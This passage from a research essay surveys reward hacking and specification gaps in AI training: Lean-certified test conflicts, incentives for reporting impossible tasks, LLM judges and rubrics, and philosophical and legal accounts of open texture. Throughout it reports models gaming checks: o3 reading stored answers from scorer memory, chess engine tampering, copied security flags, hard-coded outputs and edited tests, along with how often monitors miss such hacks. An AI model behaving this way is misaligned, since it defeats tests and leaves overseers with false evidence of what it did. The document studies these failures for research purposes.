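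Some inconclusive verdicts are right, because in 51 of the 349 tasks the altered test concerns behaviour that the description doesn't cover. For example, one description is about joining matrices side by side, but the altered test changes an entry in the product of two matrices. A faithful specification of that description can't determine what the entry should be. Other inconclusive verdicts come from failures to connect a test with the specification.

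The proof does little to help detect conflicts. Biyani and Dvijotham also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the intended behaviour as an ordinary Python program and ran the tests against it. This method found 74.8% of the conflicts when the model could see both the original and altered tests, and SpecGuard found 73.9% under the same conditions. A Lean certificate is useful because other people can recheck it without trusting the model that produced it.

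Its value still depends on the translations. A reviewer with experience of Lean examined 60 certificates for conflicts that SpecGuard had correctly identified, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were faithful, whereas 4 of Kimi K3's 15 were spurious. In one flawed case, the altered test required an error, which the specification could not represent. The connecting code returned "false" regardless of the test, so Lean certified a theorem unrelated to the test. The researchers separately examined 99 incorrect verdicts and traced 69% to the connection between specification and tests, and none to proof checking.

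Like a reference solution, an executable specification gives only one result for each input, so a test that expects a different acceptable result will appear to conflict with it.

SpecGuard also detects some accidental contradictions. Of the 22 that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from recent software projects, it identified nine, eight of them with certificates. It passed one as fine and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

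### What should an honest report earn?

A reward based only on tests discourages a policy from reporting a contradiction. Suppose two of eight attempts at a contradictory task pass by cheating, while the other six, including one accurate report of the contradiction, get zero reward. Under GRPO, each cheating attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and the accurate report has −0.58. If SpecGuard catches the contradiction in time, the designer can discard the task, but then the policy doesn't learn how to handle contradictions that SpecGuard misses.

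Paying for reports requires some care with the amount. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice. Their models had to say whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned $b$, without any check. The answer "buggy" earned $r$ if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, if the model finds such an input with probability $p$, the honest answer earns $pr$ on average and the bluff earns $b$. Training should then favour honesty when

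$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

In the experiments, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. But a much higher reward did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because the habit of answering "buggy" had spread to programs without bugs. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well on correct programs as before training.

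The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how large the reward for reporting a contradictory task should be. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, and a report earns $r$ only if SpecGuard finds a certificate. At GPT-5.6 Sol's certification rate of 51.1%, $r$ would have to be about 2 for an accurate report to earn as much on average as a cheat. But SpecGuard also raises false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks. If those also earned 2, reporting every sound task as contradictory would earn 0.12 on average, which is more than honest work earns on tasks that the policy solves less than 12% of the time. Penalizing reports without certificates would remove that incentive, but it would also penalize nearly half of the accurate reports.

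Planting the contradictions avoids much of this difficulty. A designer who alters the tests, as Zhong and colleagues did, knows which tasks are impossible and which test is at fault. The designer can then give no reward for passing those tasks, full reward for a report that names the faulty test, and no reward for a report on an untouched task. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a comparable scheme for questions that can't be answered as written. A model earns 0.3 for declining to answer and another 0.7 if a verifier confirms its explanation of what is missing, and it loses reward for declining an answerable question. The split matters because a model can refuse without understanding the problem. Models might still learn to recognise planted faults without learning to report accidental ones.

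A consistent specification with a valid proof doesn't settle when two of the shop's records belong to the same customer. Lean will accept a correct proof whether the designer compares names or whole records. Mathematicians seldom face this problem in this form, perhaps because their concepts come with definitions meant to cover every case. A proof can extend the shop's guarantee from the tested lists to all lists, but someone must first decide what "customer" means.

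## Can a judge tell an honest attempt from an off-task output?

If a designer can't define "customer" in advance, a judge, either a person or a language model, can read each output and decide whether it meets the intent of the request. A judge that opened the lookup table would see that it only stores answers, even if it passed the tests. But the judge first has to know whose intent to apply.

### Whose intent counts

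The user, the designer of the training task and the evaluator who measures the result may want different things. Suppose the policy is asked to write a function that sorts a list, and its function calls Python's built-in sort. A user would be pleased, but a designer who set the exercise to teach sorting algorithms would not want to reward it, and an evaluator who wanted to measure that skill would learn nothing from it.

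In a December 2025 write-up on cheating in evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't forbid it or the model didn't understand that it was unwelcome. This is because an unintended solution can stop the test from measuring what it was built to measure, and it puts models that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate that spirit as a separate problem.

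CAISI, a centre at NIST, gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string. GPT-5 found a write-up of one challenge online and submitted the string from it. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. They count as cheating because the evaluator wanted to measure hacking skill, but a user who only needed the string might have been glad of the shortcut.

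Other researchers also check whether the model recognised that its output was off-task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes tests of software and AI research skills run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast piece of GPU code. The program it wrote searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, disabled the step that made the timing accurate, and returned the answer it had found. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks did match what users wanted.

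METR used a language model to search transcripts for cheating and estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated intentionally. Two tasks were hard to classify. In one, the agent could use only a small subset of a library's operations, but models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores, because the scorer didn't catch every violation. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had just forgotten it, so it left this task out of its examples. In the other task, agents often assumed that the answers to some contest problems were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, though none were. METR counted this as reward hacking, because training might have instilled the habit.

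Applying NIST's definition would probably reverse both decisions. The forbidden operations produced a misleading score, regardless of what the model remembered. The agent gained nothing from searching for missing answers, so the search didn't distort the measurement.

A rule like NIST's is better suited to setting a reward. GRPO reinforces an accidental exploit as strongly as a deliberate one, so a designer should withhold the reward in both cases. Whether the exploit was deliberate matters more for choosing a remedy. A clearer prompt may help if the policy lost track of a rule, but it won't help much if the policy broke the rule deliberately.

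### Winning at chess by changing the board

Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* summarises a well-known experiment that shows how hard it can be to agree on intent even when everyone knows what happened. Palisade, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, set a model from OpenAI's o1 series against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The model tried to win by altering the position on the board or disabling its opponent. Palisade had expected models trained with reinforcement learning to push past obstacles in ways that people wouldn't want. It later found a larger effect with o3.

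Critics reply that the instructions invited this. The agent had access to a command line and unprotected game files, and the instructions told it to win against a powerful engine and suggested that it look around. People also edit such files for innocent reasons, such as practising a winning endgame or checking how an engine behaves when it is losing. The critics compare the chess result to a contractor clearing away a pile of branches that turns out to be an unlabelled sculpture, a mistake that teaches the owner something about giving instructions but little about the contractor.

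Defenders answer that chess has fixed rules, which the models know. GPT-4o received the same instructions and didn't tamper with the game unless told that normal play wouldn't work, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The o3 model also tampered when the researchers removed the suggestion to look around. Users also give agents similarly blunt orders, such as to keep working until the failing tests pass.

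The defenders are right that the difference between models is informative, but it doesn't show that the models that tampered had misread or defied the request. They may have interpreted "win" more broadly. A designer who anticipates board editing can avoid the dispute by requiring legal moves in the prompt, which makes such editing off-task on any definition.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games and had the software record every use, so no judge was needed. In the word game Wordle, for example, the answer is in a hidden file, and opening that file counts as a hack. Twelve models used a planted hack in an average of 17.2% of their trajectories, each of which was three games in a row.

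The Wordle prompt doesn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might do so out of curiosity. They argue that most hacks were deliberate, partly because a model that had hacked once nearly always did it again. This is weak evidence, since a model that thought the file was a permitted hint would also go back to it. Their experiment with stricter prompts is more persuasive, because explicitly forbidding hacking lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

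A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good solution because it looks strange. Dharna and colleagues describe several strange solutions that researchers and players came to value. The poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with bets much larger than top players then made. AlphaGo Zero replaced some traditional Go opening patterns with its own, which professionals now study. Search programs proposed physics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. As with Move 37, people's surprise was a poor guide to whether the solution was good. The poker bets and Go openings were legal moves that won games, and researchers could test the proposed experiments.

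### Sorting programs by how they pass

*EvilGenie* tests judges on programming contest problems, where the goal is usually clearer. Its 154 problems come from the hardest level of LiveCodeBench, a public collection. Each agent works for ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it can read and edit. The researchers hold back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

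The researchers sort the results by how the agent tried to pass the tests. A hard-coded program returns stored answers for some or all of the tests, or reads them from the test file. An agent modifies the testing procedure if it changes the test cases or the script. Both count as reward hacking. A heuristic solution has some structure but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, one program solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for every large one. The researchers call this misaligned behaviour, though they accept that it could be seen as a best effort. They count everything else as a legitimate attempt, whether or not it is correct.

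On 145 problems, the tests accept every correct answer. The other nine are ambiguous, because their tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem. In one of them, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer. For the input 1, every pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent would almost have to copy that answer from the test file to pass.

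The table shows results for three coding agents from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results for the clear problems are percentages of 145, and results for the ambiguous problems are counts out of nine.

| | Codex, clear | Claude Code, clear | Gemini CLI, clear | Codex, ambiguous | Claude Code, ambiguous | Gemini CLI, ambiguous |
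|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Modified tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Deleted tests | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three agents, hard-coding occurred in 4 of 435 attempts at clear problems and 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones. The sample of ambiguous problems is small, but the difference is large and suggests that unfair tests cause much of the hard-coding. Ambiguity also makes the "hard-coding" label harder to apply. A program could solve the pair problem properly for every other input and return the stored pair for the input 1. All its answers would be correct, so a user would have no reason to complain.

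Whether to count heuristic solutions as reward hacking changes the results more than any other decision. When GPT-5 judged Claude Sonnet 4's programs, it classed 4.5% as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% once heuristics were included. The question is whether a heuristic is an honest attempt, which should pass the gate and get a low score, or an attempt to fool the tests, which the gate should reject. The program that returns 0 for large inputs may be the best its author could do in ten minutes, or its author may have noticed that 0 was usually the expected answer.

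Gemini's deletion of test files is another borderline case. The agent deleted them only after its program had passed, apparently from a habit of tidying up, so it gained nothing by this. The researchers call this misaligned behaviour too, but not reward hacking. They did count one edit to the test script as a hack because it removed a time limit, even though the submitted program was correct and also passed the original script.

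### How well the judges did

The held-out tests were a poor substitute for reading the programs. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions to clear problems passed every test, including the held-out ones. Two of its three hard-coded programs for clear problems failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

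Language-model judges, which read the problem and the submitted program, did better. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts on work by Codex and Claude Code with those of human reviewers. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm, over a program with an adjustable setting. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each raised two false alarms and missed two hacks.

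These scores rest on very few cases. *EvilGenie* reports 12 true reward hacks, although its tables add up to 11, and only four are on clear problems. A judge that missed a third of all hacks would still catch all four about 20% of the time. Apart from spot checks, the researchers reviewed only programs that at least one method had flagged, so the count probably leaves out any hack that every method missed.

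Labelled examples are scarce. METR had been using language-model monitors without reliable labels to test them against, so it collected transcripts of cheating and of ordinary work in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). Longer and more complex tasks are also harder to judge. *EvilGenie* cites METR's tests of a GPT-5 monitor on such tasks, which wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with about 1% in *EvilGenie*'s own setting. Both monitors missed 16.7% of the hacks.

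### Two judges and three shortcuts

Judges agree more readily when the designer tells them what to look for. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut. The agents had to write programs to predict a value from 50 measurements, and could check their scores on a public test set. A hidden test set lacked the shortcut, so a program that relied on it would do much worse there. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then examined 1,258 runs.

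In the entity-overlap task, several rows of data come from the same source, such as one device. Each source has its own offset, which a program can't calculate from the measurements but can look up from earlier rows. In the near-duplicate task, almost every detail of a test row also appears in the training data, along with the right answer. In the no-signal task, the labels are random coin flips, so no honest program can beat 50% on average.

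Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Task | Claude judge flagged | GPT judge flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-duplicates | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| No signal | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

The 86.4% is less impressive than it looks because most no-signal runs were easy to clear. The Claude judge flagged 49 of them and the GPT judge flagged 88, with only 41 runs in common. Agents often read the public test labels, which their instructions prohibited, and used them to choose between programs. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the submitted program. So they had to decide whether a program's public score was suspiciously better than its hidden score or just lucky, and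 they differed in how large a gap they would attribute to luck. A designer who treated any use of the forbidden labels as cheating would probably have flagged many more runs.

On the other two tasks, the judges' instructions named the shortcut in each task, and the judges could see the hidden scores. A judge in ordinary training seldom has either kind of help. The designers had also decided what counted as a cheat, which reasonable people could dispute. Looking up each device's offset is sensible if a company will only ever make predictions about devices it already knows. Prasad and colleagues counted it as a cheat because they wanted programs that work on new devices, but their basic instructions didn't mention this. In half the runs, however, the prompt explicitly ruled out shortcuts based on overlap and duplication. The rate of reward hacking in those runs was 54.0%, compared with 60.2%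 without the warning, so unclear instructions explain only a small part of the hacking.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. Prasad and colleagues collected human labels for 31 runs, most of which they chose because they were hard. After they set aside the unclear ones, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The two judges agreed in 23 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those. Because most of the runs were hard, these figures are weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on typical runs.

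Using a definition based on knowledge instead of NIST's would substantially change *BAITBENCH*'s results. Both judges flagged 681 runs as reward hacking. Another model read what the agents had written about their work in these runs. The agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success in 42.7% of them, and questioned whether the method was valid in only 16.6%. A definition that required an agent to express such doubts would exclude about five of every six hacks. An agent may also have doubts that it doesn't write down, which is a good reason not to make the reward depend on them.

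### Judging with a rubric

Many requests are too open-ended for one yes-or-no verdict. For these, designers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the output meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Positive weights mark things the output should contain, and negative weights mark things it should avoid.

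Suppose the shop asks for advice on merging duplicate customer records. The rubric gives 3 points for suggesting that the shop compare e-mail addresses, 3 for warning that two people can share a name and 2 for reminding the shop to make a backup. It also has a weight of −2 for inventing features that the shop's software lacks, so an answer that invents none earns 2 points. An accurate answer that forgets the backup gets $(3+3+2)/10 = 0.8$. An answer that mentions all three items but invents a feature also gets $(3+3+2+0)/10 = 0.8$. The policy can therefore offset the penalty for a false claim by adding a sentence about backups.

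A rubric-based reward can fail in two ways. In a verifier failure, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the output doesn't meet. A rubric-design limit is a flaw in the rubric itself, so that even a perfect judge would reward a poor answer. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models that had no part in the training then graded the outputs with the same rubrics.

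Verifier failure was measured on criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The table gives the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

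Late in training with the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress was false. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, which might have seemed good enough, while GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92.1%.

Both judges failed in similar ways, but the weaker one failed about seven times as often. In 36.0% of the failures, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a compound criterion. If the shop's rubric asked how to merge two records and how to undo the merge, an answer that explained only the merge might get credit for both. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the output at most implied it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. Designers could reduce the first kind of failure by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

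Using a stronger judge did not remove the limits of the rubric design. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

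The makeup of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline. They also trained only once in each configuration, and the panel may miss some of the same errors as the judges it was checking.

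The stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95, so a better judge is worth having even with an imperfect rubric. But it can't deduct points for faults that the rubric leaves out.

### When a better judge would not help

Judges are most reliable when they can see the evidence and the designer has already ruled out the behaviour. A lookup table in a submitted program and o3's search for the stored answer both meet these conditions. When judges disagree, a designer needs to know which condition wasn't met. Two of *EvilGenie*'s disputed verdicts show the difference between the two failures.

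One problem requires positive whole numbers, but a faulty test lists 3 and 0 as the correct answer. GPT-5 wrote special code to pass the test, and the human reviewers called this reward hacking because the model had prioritized passing over solving the problem. The judges hadn't seen the tests, so they mistook the code for an ordinary error. Showing them the tests would probably have fixed this.

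In the other case, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. The agent's program calculated every answer correctly, then used stored values to print the number of digits each test required. GPT-5, as judge, classified this as reward hacking, while the reviewers considered it harmless formatting. They agreed about what the code did but disagreed about whether the exact number of digits was part of the task, so more evidence wouldn't settle the question.

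A judge has the same difficulty with the shop's two Anas, who have different e-mail addresses. A stronger model will be better at telling whether a program merges their records, but if the shop hasn't decided whether the records should be merged, the judge can only guess whether merging them is correct. Using that guess as a reward would teach the policy the judge's preference.

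## Why do task descriptions resist complete encoding?

The shop could settle what to do about the two Anas in one sentence. Whether enough such sentences would complete the task description depends on what is missing. The shop can fill gaps left by ambiguity, vagueness and unstated context if somebody asks the right questions. Open texture means that new questions can keep arising. Undecidability limits what programs can check even when every term has an exact definition.

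### Gaps that the shop can fill

A description is ambiguous if it has two or more separate readings. "Customer" could mean a person or an account, so a woman with two accounts might be one customer or two. The designer can resolve this by choosing a reading and stating it.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases and no sharp cutoff. Ana Silva of 12 Mill Road and Anna Silva of 12 Mill Rd are probably the same person. If their spellings diverge one letter at a time, the records eventually stop looking like duplicates, but no single letter makes the difference. A program can decide every case by scoring the similarity of two records and merging every pair above 0.9. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the program will treat two pairs with nearly the same score differently if one falls just above it and the other just below.

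Unstated context is information that the shop has and the description lacks. The staff may know that a father and son with the same name live at one address, or that customers who forget their passwords usually register again. People often leave such things out because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own work in which an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves pieces of data under names and returns them on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but instead of saving the data, it kept only a starting number from which it could regenerate the benchmark's predictable values. The researchers admit they hadn't thought to specify that the program must save the data users give it.

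### Cases that nobody has a rule for

A shop that has answered every question so far may still meet a case its answers don't cover. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, named this possibility "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945), where he argued against the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. In *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), Shapiro and Roberts explain that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

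Waismann's best-known example is "There is a cat next door." Suppose you go next door, see the cat, stroke it and hear it purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Observing it further wouldn't settle which is right, because nobody has ever needed a rule about such animals.

*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains the reasoning behind the example. Waismann held that we can't verify such statements conclusively because the definitions of their terms are incomplete, and that the definitions are incomplete because our descriptions of real things are. We can always add another detail to the description of a cat, and one that nobody foresaw may turn out to matter. Waismann distinguished this incompleteness from vagueness,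 which more accurate rules can remove.

The shop's similarity threshold, for example, deals with misspelled names but not with new kinds of customer. Suppose four flatmates let one software assistant buy groceries for them through a single account in its name. The shop wrote its rules assuming that whoever places an order is a person. The assistant might count as one customer, as four or as none, and nobody can determine which by checking the records more closely.

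Shapiro and Roberts discuss a real case of the same kind. People once assumed that the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who gave birth, but technology has since separated the two roles. Speakers can decide how to use the word "mother", let it have several senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these deals with this case, but other cases may remain open.

One objection is that science sometimes finds exact boundaries for terms. Waismann also imagined a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. A chemist today could determine whether it was gold by counting its protons. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether such terms escape open texture, but they point out that people also classify things for non-scientific purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The category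 "customer" is much closer to a cook's grouping than to a chemical element.

Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, a distinction that is useful to a designer. When a father and son share a name, there is a fact about how many customers they are, but the designer may not know it. With the flatmates' assistant, there is no answer until the shop decides, and only this case involves open texture.

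### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into the theory of law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In a 1958 passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* (2020), he argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning but will also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, while roller skates and toy cars are debatable. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he added that in a debatable case the rule guides an official much as an example would, so the official has to decide whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter.

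Hart explains in the same chapter that lawmakers can't settle everything beforehand because they don't know what combinations of facts the future will bring. As a result, they haven't fully decided what they want. By banning vehicles, they have chosen quiet over drivers' convenience. But they didn't consider a child enjoying an electric toy car, so they haven't decided whether quiet matters more than that child's pleasure. When such a car turns up, someone has to choose between them, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

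This complicates the idea of an intended set, because for some outputs the designer has no settled preference to discover by reflecting. The designer has to form one, and might reasonably accept or reject such an output.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that even the core was settled. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) reads this as a challenge to the idea that language alone fixes the core, since Fuller held that nobody can apply a rule without understanding its purpose. Similarly, two records in the customer list that match in every field look like an obvious duplicate, but deleting one would be a mistake if the shop had added it to test its mailing software.

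Scholars disagree about how much of Hart's argument depends on language. Hart calls natural languages irreducibly open-textured, which sounds like Waismann's view. But he also says that, language aside, we shouldn't want rules so detailed that they decide every case in advance. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, concludes that Hart's case for letting judges use discretion is mainly a policy argument about how officials should apply rules. Zeifert thinks that Waismann's giant cat and Hart's roller skates differ only in degree. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Waismann and Hart were describing different phenomena.

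Bix's reading implies that officials can instead freeze the meaning of a word by picking a few features and applying the rule to everything that has them. Hart describes this option and its drawback, that it settles future cases blindly. A designer can do the same by declaring that two records belong to one customer if and only if their e-mail addresses match. Open texture doesn't prevent anyone from writing this verifier, which has an answer for every pair of records, but the shop may come to regret some of the answers.

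### From open texture to incomplete verifiers

The argument that open texture makes verifiers incomplete can run as follows:

1. Many task descriptions depend on everyday terms such as "customer".
2. Everyday terms have open texture, so a case may always arise that their existing rules of use don't settle.
3. The designer fixes the verifier in advance, and it gives every output a reward, even if that reward is zero.
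4. The verifier will therefore accept or refuse some possible outputs on grounds that the designer never considered.
5. When the designer does consider them, the decision may go the other way.
6. So the designer can't guarantee in advance that the accepted set will match the intended set.

The conclusion follows, but premises 2 and 5 cover only what may happen. The argument therefore shows that there is no guarantee against errors, but it doesn't show how often to expect them. Premise 3 also limits the argument to cases where the designer doesn't change the verifier during training and the verifier always gives a verdict.

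Premise 2 matters even though the designer chooses the customer lists used in training. If no list contains a flatmates' assistant, nobody has to decide whether it is a customer. But the policy generates the outputs, and the words that describe the work also have open texture. The policy might write a program that leaves every record in place and hides the repeats whenever someone opens the list. Another program might send the list to an outside AI service and return whatever comes back. The shop probably hasn't decided whether either of these "removes duplicates". Hart thought that nature and human invention continually supply unfamiliar cases. In RLVR, the policy also produces them, and training makes them more common if the verifier rewards them.

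### Can exact definitions close the gap?

Stipulated and mathematical concepts look like an exception to premise 2. Waismann himself thought that mathematical concepts were closed, because the lengths of a triangle's three sides determine everything about it. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, replies that many mathematical concepts began with open texture and lost it later.

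His main example is the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Euler's formula relates the numbers of its corners, edges and faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The traditional notion of a polyhedron neither included nor excluded this solid, so mathematicians had to decide how to treat it. Some refused to call it a polyhedron, while others accepted it as a counterexample to the rule that the result is always 2 and looked for a more general theorem. The rigorous definitions that followed seem to have left no doubtful cases.

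This history partly supports the objection. People can close a concept with effort, and most mathematics problems used in RLVR rely on concepts that mathematicians have already closed. Krentsel and colleagues agree that a tightly bounded task can be described completely. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is the correct result, modulo 256, for each of the 65,536 possible pairs. A designer who also cares how much power the circuit uses would need to add another requirement.

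Stipulating a definition helps much less with the customer list. Matching e-mail addresses is an exact test, but the shop wanted to stop sending people two catalogues, and the test will leave both records for anyone who has changed e-mail address. The verifier can fully implement the definition and still reward the wrong programs, just as a proof can establish a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem.

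### Rice's theorem

Even when a designer defines a task exactly, checking whether an output meets the definition can be undecidable. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Removes exact duplicates from every list" is one such property.

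Suppose a perfect checker existed. Take any program $A$ and any input $w$, and write a new program that takes a customer list, runs $A$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then removes the duplicates from the list. If $A$ stops on $w$, the new program works on every list. If $A$ runs forever, the new program never returns anything. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether $A$ stops on $w$. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine this in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist.

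The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs. It doesn't prevent a designer from showing that a particular program works. It also doesn't apply if the verifier only has to consider lists up to a fixed length and can fail any program that exceeds a time limit. Such a verifier could in principle test every list, though there might be far too many to try.

Requiring the policy to supply a machine-checkable proof also avoids Rice's theorem, but the verifier must then reject some correct programs, because any proof system that never accepts a wrong program leaves some correct ones without a proof. This matters little if the policy can write its programs in a form that is easy to prove correct. The resources needed for tests and proofs will usually limit a designer well before Rice's theorem does.

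### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Courts apply statutes full of open-textured words every day, so institutions can clearly work with incomplete rules. Hart describes three ways they do this. A law against killing works as a plain rule because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of life, and the law can list most of these as exceptions. To control prices, a legislature may require only a "fair rate" and let a regulator work out what that means in each industry. After an accident, courts ask whether someone took due care, since nobody could list the right precautions for every situation.

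Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. A rule, such as a numerical speed limit, settles this before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves much of it for an adjudicator to settle afterwards. Rules take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because people have to predict what the adjudicator will decide and the adjudicator has to work it out. Rules therefore make sense for situations that recur often in much the same form, and standards for situations that are rare and varied.

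In the simplest case, let $F$ be the extra cost of writing a rule, $s$ the saving each time it replaces an individual decision, and $n$ the number of times that happens. The rule is worth writing if

$$n s > F$$

If a rule about changed e-mail addresses takes a designer two hours to write and saves three minutes of a person's time per case, it makes up for the time spent writing it after 40 cases. The case of the flatmates' assistant may come up only once, so it takes less work to wait and ask the shop. Rules are worth writing more often in RLVR than in most legal settings, because RLVR needs so many verdicts. One pass over 30,000 prompts, with 16 outputs for each, requires 480,000 verdicts.

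A court hears arguments about the particular case, and a higher court can correct its decision. A fixed verifier has no such process, and its reward changes the policy at once, usually before anybody has looked at the output. A language-model judge can rule on each case fast enough, but it has no more authority than the verifier to decide what the shop should want. The courts show that incomplete rules can work well when somebody with authority decides the cases the rules don't settle.

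### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing rewards to writing contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers regard this as routinely impossible. The parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts that matter. Reward designers face much the same obstacles, except that the last one becomes a technical problem, because nobody may know how to build a reward for what the designers want.

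People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating every gap as a mistake.

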